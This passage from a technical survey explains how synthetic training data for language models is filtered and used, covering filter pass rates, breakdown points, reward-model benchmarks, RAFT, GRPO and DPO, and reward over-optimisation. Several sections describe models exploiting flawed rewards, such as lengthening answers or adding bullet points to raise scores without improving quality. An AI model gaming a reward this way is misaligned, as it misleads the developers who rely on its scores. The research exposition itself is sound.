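| 90% | 90 | 180 | 67% |

The filter's error rates are the same in every row. It multiplies the ratio of wrong to right answers by ψ/φ, here 2/9. When 30% of candidates are wrong, the ratio falls from 3:7 to 2:21. When 90% are wrong, it falls from 9:1 to 2:1, which still leaves twice as many wrong answers as right ones. If 80% of candidates are wrong, a filter with φ = 0.9 would need a ψ of 0.025 for only 10% of the answers it keeps to be wrong.

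An overall error rate can therefore hide serious problems on hard prompts. Suppose the same filter receives 1,000 answers to easy prompts, 10% of them wrong, and 1,000 answers to hard prompts, 80% of them wrong. Overall, 15% of the kept answers are wrong, but the rate is 2.4% for easy prompts and 47% for hard ones, which account for 160 of the 180 wrong answers kept. In practice the gap may be wider, since a filter that is less accurate on hard prompts will also have a higher ψ on them.

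### The breakdown point

At some error rate, the filter keeps as many wrong answers as right ones. If a share p of the candidates is wrong, it keeps pψ wrong answers and (1 − p)φ right ones for each candidate supplied. Setting these equal and solving for p gives the breakdown point of Feng and colleagues:

$$p_\star = \frac{\phi}{\phi+\psi} = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

For φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.2, this is 0.82. With no filter it is 0.5, and with a perfect filter it is 1.

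Feng and colleagues study an idealised setting in which a model learns to sort examples into two classes from labels that a generator supplied. They prove that below this breakdown point, the model agrees with the best possible classifier on every test example. Above it, the model learns the two labels the wrong way round and so disagrees on every example.

The theorem assumes unlimited training data and a filter that decides on each example independently. Its restriction to two labels also matters, because all wrong labels for an example are then the same, whereas answers to an open question can be wrong in many ways. If 40% of the kept answers agree on the right number and the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong numbers, the right answer is still the most common one, and a model could plausibly learn it. But if most of the wrong answers share one misconception, a model can learn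 that misconception.

Real models also train on many topics, each with its own error rate and its own ψ. Some topics can be past the breakdown point while others are well below it, so overall performance tends to decline gradually. In Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue task, for example, accuracy rose steadily as the filter let fewer wrong answers through, although their simulations of the two-label setting did show the sudden jump that the theorem predicts. In other simulations, with limited data and the weakest filter they tried, a model trained on about 10,000 selected examples did better than models trained on more. More filtered data may therefore not always be better when the filter is imperfect.

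### A better writer that was a worse filter

Feng and colleagues also tested their theory on news summaries, where there is no simple line between right and wrong. They used the English part of XLSUM, a dataset of 307,000 training articles and 11,500 test articles with professionally written summaries. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 12.5% of the training set and had it summarise every training article. They then selected 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the summaries in one of four ways:

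- An oracle compared each summary with the human one and kept those that shared the most words with it, as measured by a score called Rouge-1.
- A Llama 3 model, fine-tuned on the full dataset, kept the summaries with the lowest perplexity, meaning those it found most probable.
- The Llama 2 generator kept the summaries that it found most probable itself.
- Random selection served as the comparison.

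Finally, they trained new copies of Llama 2 on each selection and measured the Rouge-1 scores of their summaries on the test articles.

Training on a random 12.5% produced a worse model than the generator, although the generator had learned from the same number of human summaries. Larger random selections nearly matched it. The oracle's selections beat the generator at every size, and its 12.5% also beat a model trained on all the human summaries. But the oracle had an advantage because it selected on the same measure used in the test, and it needed the human summaries that a developer would be trying to avoid using.

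Surprisingly, Llama 3 was worse than Llama 2 at selecting from Llama 2's summaries. Llama 3 wrote better summaries by Rouge-1, yet training on its selections worked about as well as training on random ones. Training on Llama 2's own selections produced a model that outperformed the generator.

The pass rates predicted this ranking. Summaries aren't simply right or wrong, so Feng and colleagues calculated the rates by treating a summary with a Rouge-1 score of 0.4 as 40% right and 60% wrong. Suppose four summaries score 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. They contain 1.4 units of "right" and 2.6 of "wrong". A filter that keeps the first two keeps 1.0 unit of each, so φ is 0.71, ψ is 0.38 and the breakdown point is 0.65. A filter that keeps the last two has a breakdown point of 0.32, and random selection gives 0.5 on average. In the experiment, filters with higher breakdown points produced better models.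 Developers can calculate the breakdown point from a labelled sample before any training.

Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favoured summaries that were easy to learn from, while Llama 3's probabilities were less closely related to the quality of Llama 2's text. They also point out that the new model benefited from more articles than the generator had trained on, so the result doesn't show that a model can improve by reselecting the same material. Rouge-1 is also a limited measure, because a summary that leaves out the word "not" can reverse the meaning and lose almost no points.

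Llama 3 wasn't prompted to judge the summaries, and it might have done better with written criteria. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to choose a filter by its general ability. It doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' finding that judges favour related models, because their judges compared answers from different models, whereas every summary here came from the same generator.

### What reward-model benchmarks measure

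Developers without their own labelled sample often start with a public benchmark. The first widely used one, RewardBench (2024), measured how often a reward model gave the better of two answers the higher score. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), the best reward models now score close to the maximum, and the test favours those trained on preferences from GPT-4.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the task harder by giving the reward model one right answer and three wrong ones. Guessing is then right 25% of the time instead of 50%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished requests from real users, in six areas:

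| Area | What the reward model must do | How the researchers checked the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Reject answers with factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | Notice broken constraints, such as avoiding the letter u | Programs, then people |
| Maths | Find the correct solution | Majority vote, then people |
| Safety | Prefer correct compliance or refusal | Written criteria, then people |
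| Focus | Reject off-topic answers | People checked the method that produced them |
| Ties | Score all right answers above all wrong ones, without strong preferences among the right ones | People |

The overall score is the plain average of the six areas, so it can hide a weakness in one of them. In Malik and colleagues' results, an 8-billion-parameter version of Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest average, 84.1. It scored 96.7 on safety but only 66.3 on precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable general model of the time, averaged 79.5.

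The benchmark's format also affects the score. If a judge prefers the right answer to any one wrong answer 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will rank the right answer above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned RewardBench 2 back into pairs in *R-Align*, and most of the models they tested scored around 90%. A developer needs to know which format a published score comes from.

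Neither version measures ψ. Every question includes a right answer, so the benchmark never tests whether a filter would reject every candidate when all of them are wrong.

Newer benchmarks mostly add specialised tests rather than replace RewardBench 2. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still uses it, alongside four other benchmarks. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) lists benchmarks for images, search-based answers and agents, and concludes that evaluation depends heavily on the task and subject. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the central problem as whether a reward model has learned the intended criterion or something that is only correlated with it.

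### How well scores predict results

A reward model's benchmark score predicts the quality of its best-of-n choices fairly well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers per prompt on seven standard tests. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87. Scores on the factuality questions were the best single predictor.

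The link between benchmark scores and downstream results can be weaker in specialised fields. For counselling dialogue, *PRMB* (2026) reports a rank correlation with best-of-n results of 0.63 for RewardBench 2 and 0.70 for its own counselling benchmark, a difference too small to show that the specialised benchmark is better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports correlations of only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, although the two alternatives it tried did worse.

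Predicting the result of reinforcement learning is harder. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues later trained a model against 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well if they shared the trained model's origins and training prompts.

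Results dropped sharply when a reward model started from a different base model than the model it was used to train, and some of the highest-scoring reward models gave no improvement. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a good reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the top-scoring reward model.

Judges can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user has frozen up during a presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the kinder reply but cites the reply's bullet points as the reason. To measure how often this happens, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write reference explanations for benchmark pairs and checked whether each judge's explanation gave the same main reason. The table compares two judges with nearly identical accuracy.

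| Benchmark | Right verdict, Qwen3-14B | Right verdict, RRM-32B | Right verdict and reason, Qwen3-14B | Right verdict and reason, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 44.5% | 30.6% |
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 70.2% | 56.0% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 41.1% | 24.5% |

Lai and colleagues used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. A judge that rewards answers simply for having bullet points judges correctly as long as the better answers happen to have them, but training can produce bullet points without better answers.

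This comparison covers only one pair of judges, and a written explanation may not reflect what determined the verdict. Gemini 3 Pro also scored highest for sound reasoning in a test where it had written the reference explanations and done the grading. But the suggestion is sound, and an audit can follow it by checking some of the judge's reasons as well as its verdicts.

Accuracy can also fail to predict training results when a judge gives nearly everything the same score. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge was accurate on a fixed test set but gave almost the same reward to all four sampled answers in each group. The training method relied on differences within the group, so these rewards provided little signal. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge spread its scores more widely and produced the better model. *Nemotron-Cascade*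 (2025) similarly found that a higher RewardBench score didn't reliably lead to a better model. Training with its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, which was much less of a problem with a 72-billion-parameter one. For reinforcement learning, a short training run with each candidate judge is better evidence than a benchmark score.

### Scoring data by its effect on real examples

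Some developers estimate whether training on an example would help, instead of judging whether the example is good. *Let Training Guide Selection* (Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called FROST that does this by comparing the gradients of synthetic examples with those of trusted real data. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how the error on an example would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. Training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the error, so if a synthetic example and the real data have similar gradients, a training step on the synthetic example should lower the error on the real data too.

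FROST scores each synthetic example by taking the dot product of its gradient and a running average of gradients from real examples. Suppose a model has two parameters and the real average is (2, 1). A synthetic example with gradient (1, 1) scores 2 + 1 = 3, and one with gradient (−1, 1) scores −2 + 1 = −1. With a step size of 0.01, training on the first should lower the real-data error by about 0.03, and training on the second should raise it by about 0.01. To save computation, FROST uses only the gradients of one layer near the model's output.

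The scores are noisy, so FROST first checks each batch's average score. If the average is moderate compared with recent batches, it keeps the whole batch. Otherwise, in the two public tests, it removes the lowest-scoring quarter of the batch and any examples with unusually high scores.

The table shows accuracy on real test data for a small image classifier with three image generators and for a small language model that turns questions into database queries. The random selections discard the same share of the data as FROST.

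| Source of synthetic data | Real data only | All synthetic data added | Random selection added | FROST's selection added | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX images | 76.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.9% | 26% |
| SANA images | 76.0% | 79.3% | 79.6% | 80.0% | 26% |
| Stable Diffusion images | 76.0% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 80.6% | 25% |
| Database queries | 57.1% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 65.7% | 20% |

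Most of the improvement comes from simply adding synthetic data, and FROST contributes about one more point. An earlier gradient-based method, GREATS, reached 65.3% on the database task, so FROST's advantage over it is small.

Filtering mattered more in a test on Meta's advertising system, where the synthetic examples were guesses about which advertisement had led to a purchase or other action. Adding all of them raised the prediction error by 0.211% compared with real data alone. Discarding 70% of them at random still left the error 0.023% above that baseline, while FROST discarded 36% and brought it 0.096% below. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that treats a change of 0.02% as significant in such systems. The synthetic examples weren't text from a language model, so the result may not carry over to model-written answers.

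Choosing the highest-scoring data is not the best policy. In a short test with the image classifier, training on high-scoring batches gave faster early gains but ended at 57.2% accuracy after 30 steps, compared with 59.9% for moderate-scoring batches. On the database task, two stricter filters both gave lower accuracy than using all the data. When Wu and colleagues discarded every batch outside the moderate range, they lost 80% of the synthetic data, and accuracy fell to 60.7%. Filtering individual examples in every batch gave 63.1%.

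FROST slowed training by 6.8% for images and 5.7% for advertising. It also needs real examples of the task, which a developer may not have. If those examples contain a common error, synthetic data with the same error can score well. Because FROST chooses data during training, there is no finished dataset to audit beforehand. Developers who want to know how many false statements it lets through still need a labelled sample.

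## Training on the selected data

Developers can fine-tune a model on the answers a filter keeps, train it on preference pairs based on the filter's verdicts, or use the filter's score as a reward in reinforcement learning. These methods differ mainly in what they do with the rejected answers. Suppose a model answers a maths problem eight times, and a checker finds two answers right and six wrong.

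### Fine-tuning on the kept answers

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard version of rejection sampling called RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning). The developer repeats the sampling, selection and fine-tuning several times, each time starting from the newly trained model. In the example, training makes the two right answers more likely. Training does not use the six wrong ones, which lose probability only because all the probabilities must add up to 1.

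STaR samples one answer per problem and restarts training from the original model in each round. ReST alternates between sampling from the current model and using reinforcement learning to train on those samples. Lambert notes that developers can apply rejection sampling after ordinary fine-tuning or after reinforcement learning.

### Using the score as a reward

Reinforcement learning also uses the wrong answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became popular after DeepSeek trained its R1 model with it, takes the rewards of all the answers to one prompt and finds their mean m and standard deviation s. It then converts each answer's reward r_i into

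$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

The result is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean in the example is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven of the eight had been right, the wrong answer would have had an advantage of −2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, so GRPO filters out such prompts as well as grading answers.

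Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second network to predict the reward and reinforces tokens that do better than predicted. Both methods limit the size of each update. With a typical limit of 20%, training stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved 20% in the intended direction since the model wrote the answer.

### Reweighting instead of deleting

RLHF usually adds the KL penalty that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries. For each prompt x, developers look for the model π that maximises

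$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the weight of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving the first equation for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). Only the KL term depends on π. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

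The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The table shows the effect on three possible answers to a question.

| Answer | Score | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 2 | 20% | 47.1% | 95.6% |
| Correct but vague | 1 | 50% | 43.3% | 4.4% |
| Wrong | 0 | 30% | 9.6% | 0.05% |

At β = 1, the weights are 0.2e², 0.5e and 0.3, or 1.48, 1.36 and 0.30, and dividing each by their total of 3.14 gives the percentages. A smaller β makes the preference for high scores much stronger, but no answer's probability reaches zero. Even at β = 0.25, the wrong answer would appear about 480 times in a million samples.

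A filter that keeps only scores of 1 or more removes the wrong answer from the dataset but leaves the clear and vague answers in their original ratio of 2 to 5. Imperfect filters also reweight the answers. A filter with φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.2 multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 4.5. A reward that scored right answers 1.5 points higher than wrong ones would have the same effect at β = 1.

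If the reward model scores an answer one point too high, the same formula multiplies the answer's weight by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 55 at β = 0.25.

Real training only approximates this solution. For reasoning tasks, developers often make the penalty very small or drop it. Without the penalty, the objective is maximised by putting all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, and only the limits on training prevent the model from reaching that point.

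### Training on preference pairs

DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, follows from the same formula. Solving it for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when developers compare two answers. Putting the remaining difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss, with y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one:

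$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO lowers the probability of each rejected answer relative to that of the chosen answer it is paired with. The loss depends only on this relative change, so the chosen answer can become less likely too. For example, the loss is the same whether the chosen answer's probability rises by half and the rejected one's halves, or the chosen answer's halves and the rejected one's falls to a sixth of its original value.

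### Training with and without the filter

Researchers can measure a filter's effect by training one model on all the data and another on only the accepted data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-Universe*, did this for agents that work in a command-line terminal. They rebuilt project folders from old agent logs, generated new tasks for them, and had a strong model, Qwen3.7-Max, attempt each task. An agent wrote tests for every task. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-27B on all the attempts and another on only those that passed every test, and measured the success of both on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark.

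| Tasks | Attempts used | Training examples | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | All | 35,100 | 56.0% |
| One project | Passed tests | 25,400 | 56.4% |
| Two related projects | All | 7,100 | 53.2% |
| Two related projects | Passed tests | 3,500 | 55.4% |

Before training, the model scored 46.2%. Filtering made almost no difference on the easier tasks, where Qwen3.7-Max passed the tests 72% of the time, and helped more on the harder ones, where it passed 49% of the time. Scores varied by 2 to 3 points between runs, so even the 2.2-point gain is uncertain. But the model did at least as well with half the data, so the failed attempts on the harder tasks added little or did harm. Training on a random selection of the same size would have shown how much of the benefit came from the tests.

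The choice of generator mattered much more than the filter. In another comparison, which used no test filter, training on the original logs lowered the score to 40.3%. Training on Qwen3.7-Max's new attempts at the tasks recovered from those logs raised it to 52.9%.

Researchers can also keep the training method and replace the correctness verdicts with other rewards. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, used GRPO to train the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on puzzles that apply a series of filters and calculations to a range of integers. When the model chose its most likely token at each step, it solved 67.3% of test problems before training. Rewarding correct answers raised this to 78.7%, while rewarding any clearly stated answer lowered it to 63.7%, and random rewards lowered it to 47.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large. When answers were sampled randomly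 instead, the reward for clearly stated answers raised average accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, so better formatting alone can produce some of the gains that researchers see in sampled answers.

### Rejection sampling compared with reinforcement learning

Xiong and colleagues compared training methods using a pool of about 860,000 maths problems whose answers a program could check. RAFT++, their improved version of RAFT, corrects for changes in the model since it wrote the answers and limits large updates as PPO does. The table shows average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

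| Method | Use of wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | None | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | None | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Repeated DPO | Rejected half of each pair | 48.8% | not reported |
| PPO | Penalty | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Penalty | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO while training only on correct answers. It improved faster than GRPO at first but slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO overtook it. By then the RAFT++ model was exploring fewer solutions because its entropy had fallen sharply, meaning that it spread probability less widely over possible next tokens.

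To find out why GRPO works, the researchers added changes one at a time to a simpler reinforcement learning method. Dropping prompts with only wrong answers helped most, and dividing by the standard deviation added little. GRPO's main advantage over the simpler method was therefore its built-in selection of prompts.

Chaudhry found a larger gap. With the same 100 prompts of mixed difficulty and 19,200 samples for each method, rejection sampling reached 69.6% and GRPO reached 78.8%. Chaudhry tried nine settings for rejection sampling on these prompts and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning of rejection sampling is unlikely to explain the gap.

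However, rejection sampling drew all its samples from the starting model, while GRPO drew new ones from the current model at each of 300 steps. In a test on 73 of the prompts, sampling in three rounds, each from the latest model, closed 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap.

Easy prompts also dominated the rejection-sampling data, because Chaudhry kept every distinct correct answer. Only 595 of 7,961 examples came from hard prompts. GRPO raised the starting model's accuracy on hard test problems from 29% to 58%, while rejection sampling brought no real improvement. Capping the number of answers kept per prompt, or sampling hard prompts more, might have narrowed the gap.

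Xiong and colleagues used thousands of times as many problems and sampled from the current model in every round, which may explain why rejection sampling did so well in their experiment. Both papers cover small models and problems with checkable answers, so neither shows how the methods compare when a reward model scores open-ended writing.

### What rejected answers add

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of rewarding right answers from the effect of penalising wrong ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 maths problems, with eight answers per problem in each round. The table gives average accuracy for one attempt and coverage (often called pass@k) for 256 attempts.

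| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Reward right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Penalise wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with a tenth of the weight on right answers | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

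Penalties alone improved results on single attempts about as much as GRPO did, without reducing coverage on MATH. Rewards alone reduced coverage by 5.7 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points and small differences in score are weak evidence.

A penalty can improve a model by shifting probability from a failed choice to its alternatives. Suppose a model choosing its next step gives "divide" a probability of 60%, "factor" 30% and "square" 10%. If it chooses "divide" and gets the problem wrong, the penalty lowers the raw score for "divide" and raises the other two scores in proportion to their probabilities, so the score for "factor" rises three times as much as the score for "square". If it instead chooses "factor" and gets the problem right, the reward lowers the scores of both alternatives, even if "square" would also have worked. Repeated rewards can therefore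 concentrate probability on the first successful method the model happens to sample.

The lost variety comes from the way training approaches the KL-regularised solution, or from leaving out the KL penalty. The solution itself preserves the proportions of equally good answers, because it multiplies their probabilities by the same factor.

How well penalties for wrong answers work depends on whether the model has better alternatives. Zhu and colleagues recommend weighting penalties more heavily when the starting model is already strong, as Qwen models are in maths. Xiong and colleagues found that training on prompts for which every answer was wrong harmed performance in tests with Llama 3.2 3B. A plausible reason is that penalizing one wrong answer in a weaker model mostly makes other wrong answers more likely.

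In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned other models on either right or wrong maths solutions from Qwen3-8B, with equal numbers in each run. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.5% on maths benchmarks after either kind of training. On general reasoning, it scored 66.2% after training on wrong solutions and 51.4% after training on right ones. The researchers attribute the higher score to sound intermediate steps and a wider range of reasoning in the wrong solutions.

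But many of the "wrong" solutions may have been right. When Tian and colleagues had a model classify the errors, it put 2,599 of the 3,660 maths solutions in a category called "Evaluation System". If the name means that the grading was at fault, the experiment is better evidence that the filter discards good data than that mistakes are valuable.

*Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) reports a different result from comparing 19,000 samples with right answers and 19,000 with wrong answers, using the same prompts for both. Training on wrong answers still brought large gains over an existing instruction-tuned model, but the results were 5% to 10% worse than with right answers. Using the same prompts makes the comparison fairer, since wrong answers tend to come from harder problems.

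*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that a model learns much more from wrong answers that are nearly right than from random errors, and trains a separate model to write plausible wrong solutions. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) combines selected wrong attempts and a correct one in a single training example. For each problem, it measures how often the generator fails and how many different wrong answers it gives. For example, if five of eight attempts fail, with the answers 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20, the failure rate is 5/8 and there are three distinct errors. These methods keep the information that an answer is wrong, which ordinary fine-tuning on wrong answers loses.

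### Recipes that combine the methods

Developers often alternate between reinforcement learning and rejection sampling. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes the following sequence for a vision-language model meant to control agents in the physical world:

1. Train the model by reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning.
2. Have the trained model write four reasoning traces for each question in a large pool.
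3. Use a judge model to reject traces that are incoherent, repetitive or poorly connected to the image, and favour questions where the remaining traces agree on the answer.
4. Return to the original pretrained model and fine-tune it on the selected traces.
5. Train the result by reinforcement learning again.

The developers use rejection sampling, an approach they credit to DeepSeek's 2025 work, because reinforcement learning is an expensive way to cover many questions. Restarting from the pretrained model probably also discards unwanted behaviors from the first round of reinforcement learning, unless they appear in the selected text. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar use of rejection sampling after reinforcement learning. Developers add as many as hundreds of thousands of new reasoning examples to their existing fine-tuning data, often bringing the total to around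 800,000.

Wu and colleagues used no reinforcement learning for their terminal agent. They rebuilt 68,263 project folders, removed duplicates and overlaps with the benchmark, and had a judge model check whether each remaining folder contained enough material to work with. This left 37,273. After generating and testing solutions, they had 31,977 training examples:

| Type of example | Number |
|---|---|
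| Task in one project | 25,386 |
| Task across two projects | 3,512 |
| Conversation with several requests | 3,079 |

Two epochs of training on these examples (about 1.42 billion tokens) raised the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 46.2% to 58.1%. The developers cut failed stages from the end of conversations but kept earlier failures that the agent later repaired. About 70% of the conversations contain such a repair, so the model also trains on examples of recovering from mistakes.

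### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether training a model on its own selected answers gives it new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They usually compare coverage before and after training. If the starting model already solves a problem once in 256 attempts, solving it every time after training is arguably an improvement in reliability.

Chaudhry's results support the reliability view. GRPO raised the average accuracy of sampled answers from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%. But with 64 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 98.0% of 100 test problems, slightly more than the trained models' 95.7% to 96.7%. Chaudhry notes that this agrees with a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the GRPO-trained model also scored below the starting model on MATH with 256 attempts per problem.

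These tests leave little room for new abilities to show, because when the starting model already solves 98% of the problems, training can add at most two points. On AIME 2025, which is harder, GRPO raised coverage from 46.7% to 50.0% and the method with reduced rewards raised it to 56.7%, gains of one and three problems. Coverage can also overstate what the starting model could do, because some of its 256 attempts at a numerical answer will be right by luck or through bad reasoning.

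Higher coverage doesn't prove that an ability is new either. When Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode off, penalties alone raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0% with one attempt and 98.0% with 64. Before this training, the model had already reached 94.5% and 97.8% with thinking on, so training seems to have made an existing ability available under a different prompt.

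The reweighting formula helps explain why the two views are hard to separate. At β = 0.1, if one answer scores one point higher than all the others, its probability relative to theirs increases by a factor of about 22,000. An answer with an original probability of one in a billion would rise to about one in 45,000. But a training run with 19,200 samples would almost certainly never produce that answer, so the run could not reinforce it directly.

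Training on easier problems can still teach a model to solve harder ones that it almost never solved before, just by making each step more reliable. Suppose a solution takes five steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, independently, so it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts on average. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 60%, it solves the whole problem about 8% of the time.

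The limit is different when the selected answers come from a stronger model, which can supply solutions that the trained model would rarely or never find by itself. Wu and colleagues also tested their agent on EvoCode-Bench v2, a benchmark of long coding projects that credits a stage if any of four attempts passes it and every stage before it. Training on Qwen3.7-Max's solutions raised the agent's score from 6.3% to 20.1%, though four attempts are too few to show what the original model could do with hundreds.

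## Spotting errors that the filter scores highly

A random audit shows how a filter scores typical candidates. But best-of-n and reinforcement learning favour the highest-scoring candidates, which include both excellent answers and answers the filter overrates. The share of overrated answers can grow as developers select more strictly.

Suppose 89% of a generator's answers are ordinary, 10% are excellent, and 1% are bad but contain a feature that the reward model scores highly. The reward model gives these three groups scores of 5, 9 and 10, respectively. Best-of-n then picks a bad answer whenever at least one of the n answers is bad, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

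| n | Average score | Ordinary | Excellent | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.45 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 6.53 | 63% | 33% | 4% |
| 16 | 8.53 | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| 64 | 9.47 | 0.1% | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 9.92 | 0% | 8% | 92% |

The score rises all the way down the table, while the share of excellent answers peaks and then falls sharply. This is over-optimisation, which means selecting so hard on a score that true quality falls as the score rises. An audit of 300 random candidates would contain only about three of the bad answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three possible outputs. The reward ranks the two common ones correctly but gives its highest score to the worst, which the generator writes only 2% of the time.

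Some scoring errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n makes the same choices. It also summarises a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, which found that selecting more strictly on an imperfect score can improve quality steadily, reduce it from the start, or reduce it and then improve it.

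### Measuring the peak

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

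The gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation erodes them. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trial. They settled on the one for best-of-n using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

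The gain from best-of-n peaks where the slope α − 2βd is zero, at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is a gain of 1.00 at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 candidates. The gain is 0.90 with 16 candidates and 0.95 with 1,000. With 60,000 candidates it falls to 0.66, about the same as with four.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.48, where the KL divergence is about 20 and the gain is 1.79. In the experiments, reinforcement learning also needed more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

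The gold score peaked higher with larger proxies. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, because with fewer the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The gold model doesn't make the mistakes people make when they judge an answer, such as approving one that only looks right. Gao and colleagues say these mistakes are a second source of over-optimisation, which their experiment leaves out.

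### How far the labels can support selection

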